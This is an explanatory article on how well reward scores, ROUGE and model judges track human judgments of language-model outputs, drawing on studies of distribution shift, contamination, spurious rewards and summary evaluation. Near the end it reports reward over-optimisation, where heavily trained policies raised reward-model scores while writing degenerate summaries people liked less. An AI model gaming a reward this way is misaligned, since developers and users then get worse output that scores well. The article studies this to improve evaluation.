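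Accuracy still fell on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of reusing the same test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have owed more of their score to adaptation to those sets, and improvements on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not cope with even this small change. Details of how people had cleaned the data were apparently enough to move the scores by ten points or more.

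This is fairly encouraging for a team comparing two versions of a model, because the old tests gave a good indication of which classifier would be more accurate on new images, even though they gave a poor estimate of how accurate each would be.

The pattern holds for much larger shifts too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of both image tests, satellite pictures, wildlife camera photographs and a synthetic task of judging an object's position. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. The paper offers a simple model with normally distributed data to explain the difference. In this model,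 the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the spread of the inputs and the relations among their features.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative. Noisy training data and "nuisance" features, which have nothing to do with the right answer, are enough to cause this. A model can fit wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features, which may do little harm on familiar inputs but a lot on inputs where those features take other values. Shortcuts, which are easy features that happen to go with the right answer in the training data, can have the same effect if the model relies on them instead of the features that matter. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error under such conditions.

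The image results are only a limited guide for judging a language model's reward, for two reasons. First, the correlations cover models of widely differing quality, while a team usually compares two nearly identical versions. If models scatter around the line by a point or so, the line cannot predict which of two models half a point apart will do better elsewhere. Second, image tests have correct labels, whereas a reward model's scores are noisy and partly reflect shortcuts such as length. Training on those scores therefore comes close to the conditions that Sanyal and colleagues describe, although nobody has shown that their theorem applies to this case.

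### Three ways of training, three shifts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting better outputs from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Supervised training taught the model to imitate reference answers. Best-of-16 sampling drew 16 outputs from the supervised model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning trained the supervised model further to raise its score from the reward model, with a KL penalty.

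For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues used the Reddit posts and human comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, and tested out-of-distribution performance on news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, and a policy's score was its win rate. They defined the generalisation gap as the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score.

All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts, but best-of-16 sampling still came first, reinforcement learning second and supervised training last. The gaps between them were also similar, so by the equation above, most of the advantage over supervised training carried over to news.

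Kirk and colleagues attribute the loss on news in this experiment to the supervised model's weaker summaries rather than to the reward model. The reward model agreed with human choices in 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. But labellers also agree with each other less often about news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach, so the reward model may not have become any worse at judging summaries. Best-of-16 sampling also lost exactly as much as the supervised model it draws from, and it should have lost more if the reward model had become much worse at choosing.

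For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues evaluated models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on machine-generated instructions. The in-distribution test used new instructions generated in the same way. They also used two other tests: AlpacaEval, which collects instructions from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which asks for several steps in one prompt, often with each step building on the last. Reinforcement learning outperformed best-of-16 sampling and supervised training on all three tests. The gap between in-distribution performance and performance on AlpacaEval was about the same for each method. On Sequential Instructions, which is further from the training data, the gap was much smaller for reinforcement learning than for the other methods, so its advantage grew.

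The result depended on the measure. When GPT-4 compared the policies with each other, reinforcement learning and best-of-16 sampling both did about 3.5 percentage points better against supervised training on AlpacaEval than on the original test. When it compared them with reference answers, there was no difference in the gaps. Kirk and colleagues describe the results as mixed once they control for in-distribution performance. On the easier shifts, reinforcement learning generalised about as well as supervised training or slightly worse.

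Still, reinforcement learning beat supervised training in absolute terms on every test, so a gain on familiar prompts at least reliably predicted the direction of the change on unfamiliar ones. Kirk and colleagues also ran experiments with another family of models, splitting the Reddit posts in three ways so that training and test posts differed systematically. For the largest model, the order of the three methods stayed the same under every split. But all these comparisons were between whole training methods, which differ much more than a checkpoint and its successor do. The results also rely on GPT-4 as the only judge. Kirk and colleagues checked that its verdicts tracked human preferences, but they did not have people evaluate the policies.

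They also found that reinforcement learning made the model's summaries less varied, a drawback that an average score does not measure. Summaries of the same post became much more alike, and summaries of different posts became somewhat more alike. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied supervised model, lowered both performance and variety.

### Forecasting a long training run

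Developers of reasoning models use held-out reward to make forecasts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They held out 1,000 random problems from a set of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of correct attempts.

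They described the rise of the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing time used so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which half of the total gain has been reached, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve climbs. For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The fit gave a predicted ceiling of 0.645, and the measured pass rate stayed close to the curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of a central value, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

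The forecast is impressive, but less of the curve was left to predict than the doubling of computing time suggests. With the published values for this run ($B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$), the formula puts 93% of the total gain before 50,000 GPU-hours and nearly 98% before 100,000. The forecast correctly predicted that the curve would flatten and at what level. This is useful because the power law used for earlier stages of training, applied to the same data, predicted that the model would end up solving everything.

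Some training methods also had higher held-out pass rates early on but levelled off at lower ones, so a team that chose between two methods by their pass rates after a short run could have picked the worse one. Fitting the whole training curve is one way to avoid this.

These results are for problems from the same source. Khatri and colleagues also looked at other tests, including AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Scores there generally rose along with the held-out pass rate, and larger models and longer answers helped on both. The one clear exception was that when each training step used a small batch of problems, performance on the other tests stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate continued to rise. Memorised training problems can't easily explain this, because the held-out set contained only new problems, and nor can a biased reward model, because the reward was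 a check of the answer. The policy was apparently improving specifically on problems from that source.

Larger batches avoided the early stall and raised the held-out ceiling from about 0.61 to 0.645, so the better training method did end up with the higher held-out score. But the score could not be used to tell when further training in a small-batch run stopped helping elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues report a correlation between performance on held-out prompts and performance elsewhere, but say that a full study of generalisation was beyond their scope.

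### Training on one set of prompts, watching another

A team can look for this kind of divergence by tracking the reward on prompts from a different source during training. Chang and colleagues did so in the last stage of training Rufus-Air, which used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a publicly available reward model and a length penalty. Every five steps, they used the same reward model to score answers to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult questions and creative-writing requests taken from Chatbot Arena. The two sources differ considerably, with preferred answers averaging 79 tokens in HH-RLHF and over 1,000 in the collection from Chatbot Arena.

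Arena-Hard also has its own scoring, in which a separate language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The last stage raised this win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on the difficult questions and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. So training on short conversations against one scorer improved long answers to different prompts, as judged by another scorer. This is much better evidence that gains carry over to other inputs than a rise on held-out HH-RLHF prompts would have been.

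Scores elsewhere barely changed. IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 80.0 to 80.7. AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and when Chang and colleagues repeated an evaluation of the same checkpoint on AIME 2025, the score changed by 4.6 points, so the AIME results are too noisy to show a benefit or a small harm. Setups the team tried earlier had clearly harmed the model. Training on HH-RLHF prompts without filtering out defective examples made it worse at coding and following instructions. With HelpSteer3, a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

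The released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29. Chang and colleagues mark it on the reward curves but give no rule for choosing it in their description of this stage. If the reward on Arena-Hard prompts influenced the choice, the win rates on the same prompts are probably a little too high. The issue is clearer in an earlier stage, where the team trained the model to write programs. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and reported that score, 75.9, as the result, a gain of 7.3 points. Because the gain is so large and the benchmark has 1,055 problems, luck in picking the peak can account for only a small part of the gain.

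In other stages of the same project, gains carried over to new conditions. After training on tasks in artificial software environments, the model's score rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a test with real software tools, and by 9.8 on simulated customer service for a shop. After training to search the web, it improved by 3.0 to 5.4 points on three outside tests with a search engine not used in training. But a gain can disappear before release. One stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6 to 67.8, and two stages later the released model scored 65.6 again.

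### Prompts the model has already seen

A prompt that developers kept out of reinforcement learning may still have been in the text the model first trained on, a problem researchers call contamination. A comparison between the old and new versions can still be valid, because both usually share that initial training and may benefit equally. But the gain is misleading if further training makes the model better at using what it memorized.

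Checking for contamination is laborious. Chang and colleagues searched their 9 million supervised examples for eight-word phrases from the tests they planned to report. For the mathematics and science tests, they also used a model that finds passages with similar meanings, and read the closest matches themselves. They removed 4,187 examples. Most of the confirmed leaks among the mathematics and science tests were problems from AIME 2024, copied word for word or lightly reworded. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these filters cannot rule out all leakage. The filters also covered only the data the team added, not the data another developer had used to train the base model.

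*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed that a model's test score can rise substantially without the model learning anything from the reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, was trained with random rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test problems rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding *wrong* answers raised it by 24 points, and rewarding correct ones by 29. It would therefore be a mistake to credit most of the 29-point gain to the reward. The same spurious rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

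Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code to work through a problem, though it cannot run the code, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. A random reward can have this effect, though it favours no answer over another, because the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that tends to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write.

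Wu and colleagues suggested another explanation, memorization, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in more than half the cases, but never did so for a set of problems published after the model's release. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, and on these only correct rewards produced consistent improvement.

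Both explanations could be true, since a model may prefer code and also remember MATH-500. Of the two, only the preference for code could help users with new mathematics problems. Telling these effects apart requires problems written after the model's first training stage.

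## How well do reward scores agree with human judgments of summaries?

A mathematics problem has one correct answer, but a Reddit post can have many good summaries. For a long time, researchers scored a machine's summary by its resemblance to a reference, a summary of the same text that a person had written. The usual measure was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. A common version of the score is

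$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2 \times \text{shared}}{\text{total in the summary} + \text{total in the reference}}$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 when the two texts contain exactly the same words or pairs.

Suppose the poster's own summary is "The landlord kept my deposit after I moved out", and two systems produce these:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| I left my flat and the owner won't return the money | 0.30 | 0 |
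| The landlord kept my deposit after he moved out | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The first is a good summary, but the only words it shares with the reference are "I", "my" and one "the". The second shares eight words out of nine but wrongly says that the landlord moved out. Reward models handle this kind of mistake much better. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) scored the original above the altered version about 97% of the time.

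One remedy is to collect several reference summaries for each text, so that a good summary has more chances to match one. *References Matter* (2025) tested this on two sets of human-rated summaries. For summaries by older systems, adding references steadily improved agreement between automatic scores and human ratings of individual summaries, though agreement remained weak. For summaries by large language models, the extra references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement.

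### Single summaries and whole systems

During training, a team uses the reward scores of individual summaries to determine which outputs become more likely. Afterwards, it compares the average scores of two versions of the model. A scorer can be bad at scoring individual summaries but good at comparing versions.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out the two standard ways to measure agreement. Let $x_{ij}$ be the automatic score of system $i$'s summary of document $j$, and $z_{ij}$ the human rating of the same summary. With $M$ documents,

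$$r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \text{Corr}_i(x_{ij}, z_{ij}) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = \text{Corr}_i(\bar x_i, \bar z_i)$$

The summary-level correlation measures how well the scores match the ratings across the systems' summaries of the same document, averaged over all documents. The system-level correlation measures how well the systems' average scores over all documents match their average ratings.

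Suppose the true average quality of the systems has a standard deviation of 0.3. For any one document, the automatic score and the human rating each equal the system's average quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the two kinds of noise are independent. The expected correlation for the summaries of one document is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 0.08$$

After averaging over 100 documents, the noise has a variance of only 0.01, and the correlation between the averages is

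$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.01} = 0.90$$

If everything follows a bell curve, the scorer ranks two summaries of the same document as humans do about 53% of the time, barely above chance, and two systems as humans do about 86% of the time. Real metrics show the same pattern with a smaller gap. On one collection of news summaries, Deutsch and colleagues estimated ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings at around 0.6 for systems and 0.3 for summaries.

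Averaging removes only errors that vary independently from document to document. Suppose the scorer also gives some systems higher scores on every document, perhaps because their summaries are longer, and this bias is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 0.3 across systems. The system-level correlation would then fall from 0.90 to 0.65, and adding more documents could not raise it above 0.71.

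Random and consistent scoring errors also affect training differently. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using scores for many summaries, so random errors partly cancel and mostly slow learning. A consistent error, such as a bonus for length, does not cancel, and the policy learns it. In best-of-n sampling, random errors don't cancel in this way because each choice depends on a handful of scores for a single post.

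### The Reddit experiment

In 2020, researchers usually trained summarisation models to imitate human summaries and evaluated the models with ROUGE. That year, Stiennon and colleagues published a study of whether training on human choices between summaries would do better. About two-thirds of their Reddit posts were about relationships, and more than half came from a single forum.

The researchers collected their nearly 65,000 comparisons in batches and trained each new reward model on all the labels they had so far. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. New labellers practised on a shared set of comparisons, where they could sometimes see which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

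Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. They then used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how confident they were. Only one person judged most comparisons, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's work came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers dismissed the lowest-performing labellers. The labelling took thousands of hours in total.

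The main test measured how often labellers preferred a policy's summary to the one the poster had written. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with the reward model, won 61% of these comparisons. A policy ten times larger that had only learned to imitate posters' summaries won 43%. With 6.7 billion parameters, the reward-trained policy won about 70%. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of this policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from the imitation-trained policy of the same size. The reward-trained policies improved on every dimension that labellers rated, most of all on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary contains.

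Their summaries were also longer. To separate length from the rest, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to the labellers' choices in which the log-odds of preferring system A's summary to system B's are

$$a_A - a_B + b \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the systems' strengths, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, and $b$ measures how strongly labellers favour longer summaries. Setting the last term to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. This lowered the win rates against posters by about five percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained policy of the same size.

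Labellers clearly preferred the reward-trained policies' summaries to those of the imitation-trained policies, even though the reward-trained policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE. A team relying on ROUGE would have wrongly concluded that the imitation-trained policies were better.

### Can a scorer agree with people more than they agree with each other?

The win rates compare whole systems. To measure agreement on individual summaries, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs in which the same policy had written both summaries of a post, so a scorer could not succeed just by recognising the better policy. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer chose the same summary as a labeller. The last column is for a rule that always picks the longer summary.

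| Policy that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | Larger reward model | Smaller reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained, 1.3 billion, Reddit | 68.6 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| Imitation-trained, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 70.8 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Reward-trained, 6.7 billion, Reddit | 60.4 | 62.3 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| Imitation-trained, 6.7 billion, news | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 62.4 |

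ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the imitation-trained policies' summaries, but only 50% of the time on the reward-trained policy's, which is no better than guessing. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from about 70% to 62%, as did labellers' agreement with each other. The pairs had probably become harder to separate, since Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's summaries of the same post more alike. The reward model still agreed with labellers roughly as often as they agreed with each other. However, the figure for labellers on these pairs has a standard error of almost six points, so it is too imprecise to tell whether the model did slightly better or slightly worse than a person.

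These are the pairs that matter for training the policy further, because a policy that already writes good summaries can improve only if the reward is higher for the better of two good ones. On these pairs, the larger reward model's preference differed from a labeller's nearly four times in ten.

Some of the disagreement is the labellers' own, which limits how well any scorer can do. Suppose every labeller independently picks the better summary with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

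$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

On the news summaries, labellers agreed 66.9% of the time, which gives $p = 0.79$. A perfect scorer would then match a single label 79% of the time, so the reward model, at 66.5%, would have plenty of room to improve. But suppose instead that labellers all agree on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, which are matters of taste. They would again agree about 67% of the time, but no scorer could match a single label more often than that. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

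Human judgments are more reliable when several people label each pair. In a small set of news comparisons with at least three labellers each, the larger reward model matched the majority 80% of the time, with a standard error of six points. On one set of Reddit pairs, the researchers' own choices agreed with a single labeller 78% of the time, with the larger reward model 78% of the time, and with the majority of several labellers 84% of the time. This suggests that the reward model was about as good a judge as one trained labeller, but not as good as three.

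### From Reddit to news

The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. That is impressive for a model that wasn't trained on any such comparisons, but it is only about four points better than always picking the longer summary, which agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time. (The study's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but the full results give 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for the length rule.)

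The policies transferred well too. Labellers rated summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail from 1 to 7 for overall quality:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reward-trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation-trained on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
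| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained with the Reddit reward was rated nearly as high as one trained on news, though its summaries had little more than half as many characters. Its ratings rose with summary length, so it might have done better with longer summaries.

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that copying an article's first three sentences beat the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that it would still have been slightly ahead at the same length. They looked at 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally "highlights" from the news sites, often intended for people who had already read the headline.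 For years, researchers had used ROUGE to measure how closely summaries resembled these highlights.

### Length, coverage and accuracy

Longer summaries can cover more, so labellers often have good reason to prefer them, and a reward model that agrees with the length rule is not necessarily biased. For a better test, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers and the reward models compare the versions before and after. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 66% (or 63%, according to the study's main text). So the reward model favoured length more than people did.

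A bias like this could produce the summariser's gain of 0.20 from the earlier example without any help from quality. Suppose the reward model adds one point too many for each unit of the logarithm of length. A new version that writes the same quality of summary but 22% longer gains

$$1.0 \times \log 1.22 = 0.20$$

Other errors depended on the reward model's size. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only about a third of the time, while the larger one did so about three-quarters of the time. But when the choice was between a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%. Although a larger reward model is more accurate on average,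 it can be less accurate on some kinds of summary.

Coverage can also conflict with factual accuracy. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about breaking down while she tries on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. This covers both of her worries, but she never quite says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other summary says she thinks she will turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses the wider situation. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

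The labelling instructions listed several qualities for people to weigh, in rough order of importance, and placed both capturing the post's essence and being clear ahead of accuracy. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same priorities. Reward can then rise while accuracy falls, because a summary that states more facts has more chances to get one wrong. If each statement is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, a summary with two statements has no errors 90% of the time, while one with four has none 81% of the time. A single preference label shows only whether the labeller thought the extra coverage was worth the risk of error.

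### Sixteen systems and a hundred articles

Researchers needed many systems' summaries of the same texts to compare automatic scores with human ratings more systematically. In 2021, Fabbri and colleagues published SummEval, which has expert and crowd-worker ratings of 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles.

The experts and crowd workers were measuring different things. *Rating Roulette* (2025) calculated agreement among the raters with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement among experts was 0.80 for factual consistency with the article, 0.59 for fluency, and 0.40 for relevance (the choice of what to include). Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. A reward model trained on one group's ratings could therefore look poor when tested against the other's.

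Even with 1,600 rated summaries, SummEval gives only a rough idea of how well ROUGE ranks systems. Deutsch and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which without ties is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Guessing would give a $\tau$ of 0. Bootstrapping over both systems and articles, they found a 95% interval for ROUGE-2 of −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 could be ranking anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs wrongly. They thought the extremes unlikely. An older collection with 58 systems gave a narrower interval, from 0.49 to 0.74.

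A later review, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), found that many studies of automatic metrics reported either no correlation with human judgments or inconsistent correlations. The studies also differ in their tasks, statistics and quality of human ratings, so their results are hard to compare.

Most teams never need to rank 16 assorted systems. They want to know whether a new system is better than a similar one, and that is a harder problem. In the example with 100 documents, the system-level correlation was 0.90 when the systems' true quality had a standard deviation of 0.3. If the systems are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same scorer with the same noise has a correlation of

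$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.01} = 0.20$$

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect in real data. They found that recent papers typically claimed an improvement of half a point of ROUGE-1 on a scale of 100, then recalculated $\tau$ using only pairs of systems at most half a point apart. On SummEval, $\tau$ fell from 0.45 to 0.08. On REALSumm, a similar collection with 25 systems, it fell from 0.73 to 0. BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's representations of their meanings, did better, but its $\tau$ on SummEval still fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

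The closest fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.08 means about 13 right and 11 wrong. The human ratings are also uncertain. The same researchers estimate that system rankings based on two sets of 100 rated articles would have a $\tau$ of at most about 0.85 with each other. Some of ROUGE's apparent mistakes on close pairs must therefore be mistakes in the human ranking. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that many small reported gains are not real, although steady improvement over years probably is real.

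The old and new versions of the summariser are also closely matched. The reward model scores summaries much better than ROUGE does, and averaging its scores over thousands of posts would remove most of the random error. But consistent error would remain, and the closer the two versions are in true quality, the less of it is needed to reverse their order. A high correlation across a dozen very different systems is therefore only weak evidence that a gain of 0.20 between two checkpoints reflects better summaries.

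### Model judges since 2025

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from language models that grade summaries from written instructions. Developers use these judges both to evaluate models and to supply rewards. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, but that researchers in each field rarely draw on the other's work. Both take a text and return a score that should match human opinion. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations were to the other field.

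One of Gehrmann's examples is the Reddit experiment, which compared its reward models with ROUGE but not with newer metrics based on similarity of meaning. The criticism is fair because BERTScore already existed in 2020 and later ranked SummEval's systems much better than ROUGE did, so ROUGE was a weak baseline. However, SummEval's rankings of systems don't show how well BERTScore would have done on pairs of Reddit summaries from one policy.

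Gehrmann also tested recent language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries in several languages. Each model received the annotators' instructions and decided whether the article supported everything in the summary. Across 7,793 summaries, the models' verdicts correlated with the human ones at between 0.42 and 0.50. An older, smaller model trained on SEAHORSE's labels reached 0.59.

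The best language model agreed with the human label 74% of the time. Human annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, so much of the model's disagreement with the labels could come from noise in the labels. The smaller model's result shows that the labels also contained something the language models missed. As Gehrmann acknowledges, what they missed may have been partly the annotators' habits rather than anything about factual support. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, much more than either agreed with people, so one is a poor check on the other.

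Model judges have been more successful at ranking whole systems. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases that summarise German court decisions, compared a judge's average scores with human rankings for ten model configurations. The $\tau$ was 0.82, so if there were no ties, the judge and the humans put 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order. But many of those pairs were easy to order because the models differed greatly in strength.

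Results for single summaries are weaker. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025) tested summaries of Indian consumer-law cases, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge's scores had correlations of between 0.43 and 0.52 with human ratings on four aspects of quality, such as accuracy and oversimplification. Human raters gave these summaries more than 4 out of 5 on average, and correlations are usually lower when ratings vary little. GPT-4o mini was also a small model even for its time. On SummEval, the best judge in *Rating Roulette* reached an agreement of 0.73 with experts on factual consistency, but agreement on fluency was low and sometimes negative. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge's agreement with human ratings even depended on whether its five-point scale ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7.

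Some comparisons with human agreement make a judge look better than it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) had three people and a model judge score 240 items for coverage. The people's scores had correlations with each other of 0.72 to 0.78, and the judge's had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of the three. The paper treats this as comparable to the lower end of human agreement. But an average of three people is less noisy than one person and so easier to predict. If people's errors are independent, a fourth person as reliable as the other three would have a correlation with their average of about

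$$\frac{0.756}{\sqrt{0.756 + 0.244/3}} = 0.83$$

where 0.756 is the mean correlation between two people. By that standard the judge was clearly less reliable than a human annotator, though still useful for averages over many items.

The broadest recent comparison is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). They collected summaries from five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The source texts ranged from very long documents to European laws in 24 languages. For each text, three crowd workers ranked the five models' summaries and a human reference without knowing which was which. The same five models also judged the summaries, but none judged its own.

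People ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and the judges did so in 70% to 95%. So the judges did not generally prefer machine-written text, which was a reasonable worry. But this test too is easy, because the gap between the human summaries and the models' was large. Judges that pass it could still disagree with people about which of two models is better.

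Ratings of individual qualities were more mixed. Crowd workers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The judges also favoured the human summaries on information and faithfulness, but the differences were smaller or reversed on coherence and conciseness. Liu and colleagues think that earlier studies found model summaries as good as human ones because they asked only for an overall preference, so raters could overlook missing information in a fluent summary. That can't be the whole explanation, since the overall rankings in their own study also favoured the human summaries. The quality of the human references matters too, and theirs were evidently better than the quick summaries that Reddit posters added to their own posts,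 or the highlights on news sites.

Even factual accuracy scores depended on the rule used to check them. In the part of the study that used science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when a checker accepted only statements found in the source. When the checker also accepted statements that outside sources confirmed, the human summaries scored higher, because human writers more often add correct background. The instructions for the Reddit labellers followed the stricter rule and capped the accuracy rating of any summary that included something not in the post. A reward model trained to follow that rule would penalise a helpful explanation in the same way as a made-up claim.

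## What happens to true quality as the reward is pushed higher?

Agreement rates describe only summaries that existing policies write, and further training changes what a policy writes. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far training could push the reward before the scores became useless. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

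Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training labellers liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. At the extreme, summaries with higher reward tended to be worse. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to any proxy, including the rubrics and software tests that many developers now use as rewards.

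The heavily trained policy wrote very strange summaries. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a rude plea for help. Its summary of a tenant's post about a broken fridge described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by much the same plea. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

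ROUGE was an even worse target than the reward models. In a second experiment, Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models. Labellers' approval of the selected summaries peaked after fewer samples, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models.

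### Why held-out posts hide the turn

A held-out reward evaluation would not have shown this decline. The policy used the same stock phrases for posts about gymnastics, flatmates and fridges, so those phrases presumably raised the reward on new posts as much as on training posts.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, too, selection alone raises the average reward as $n$ grows, even after labellers start to like the selected summaries less.

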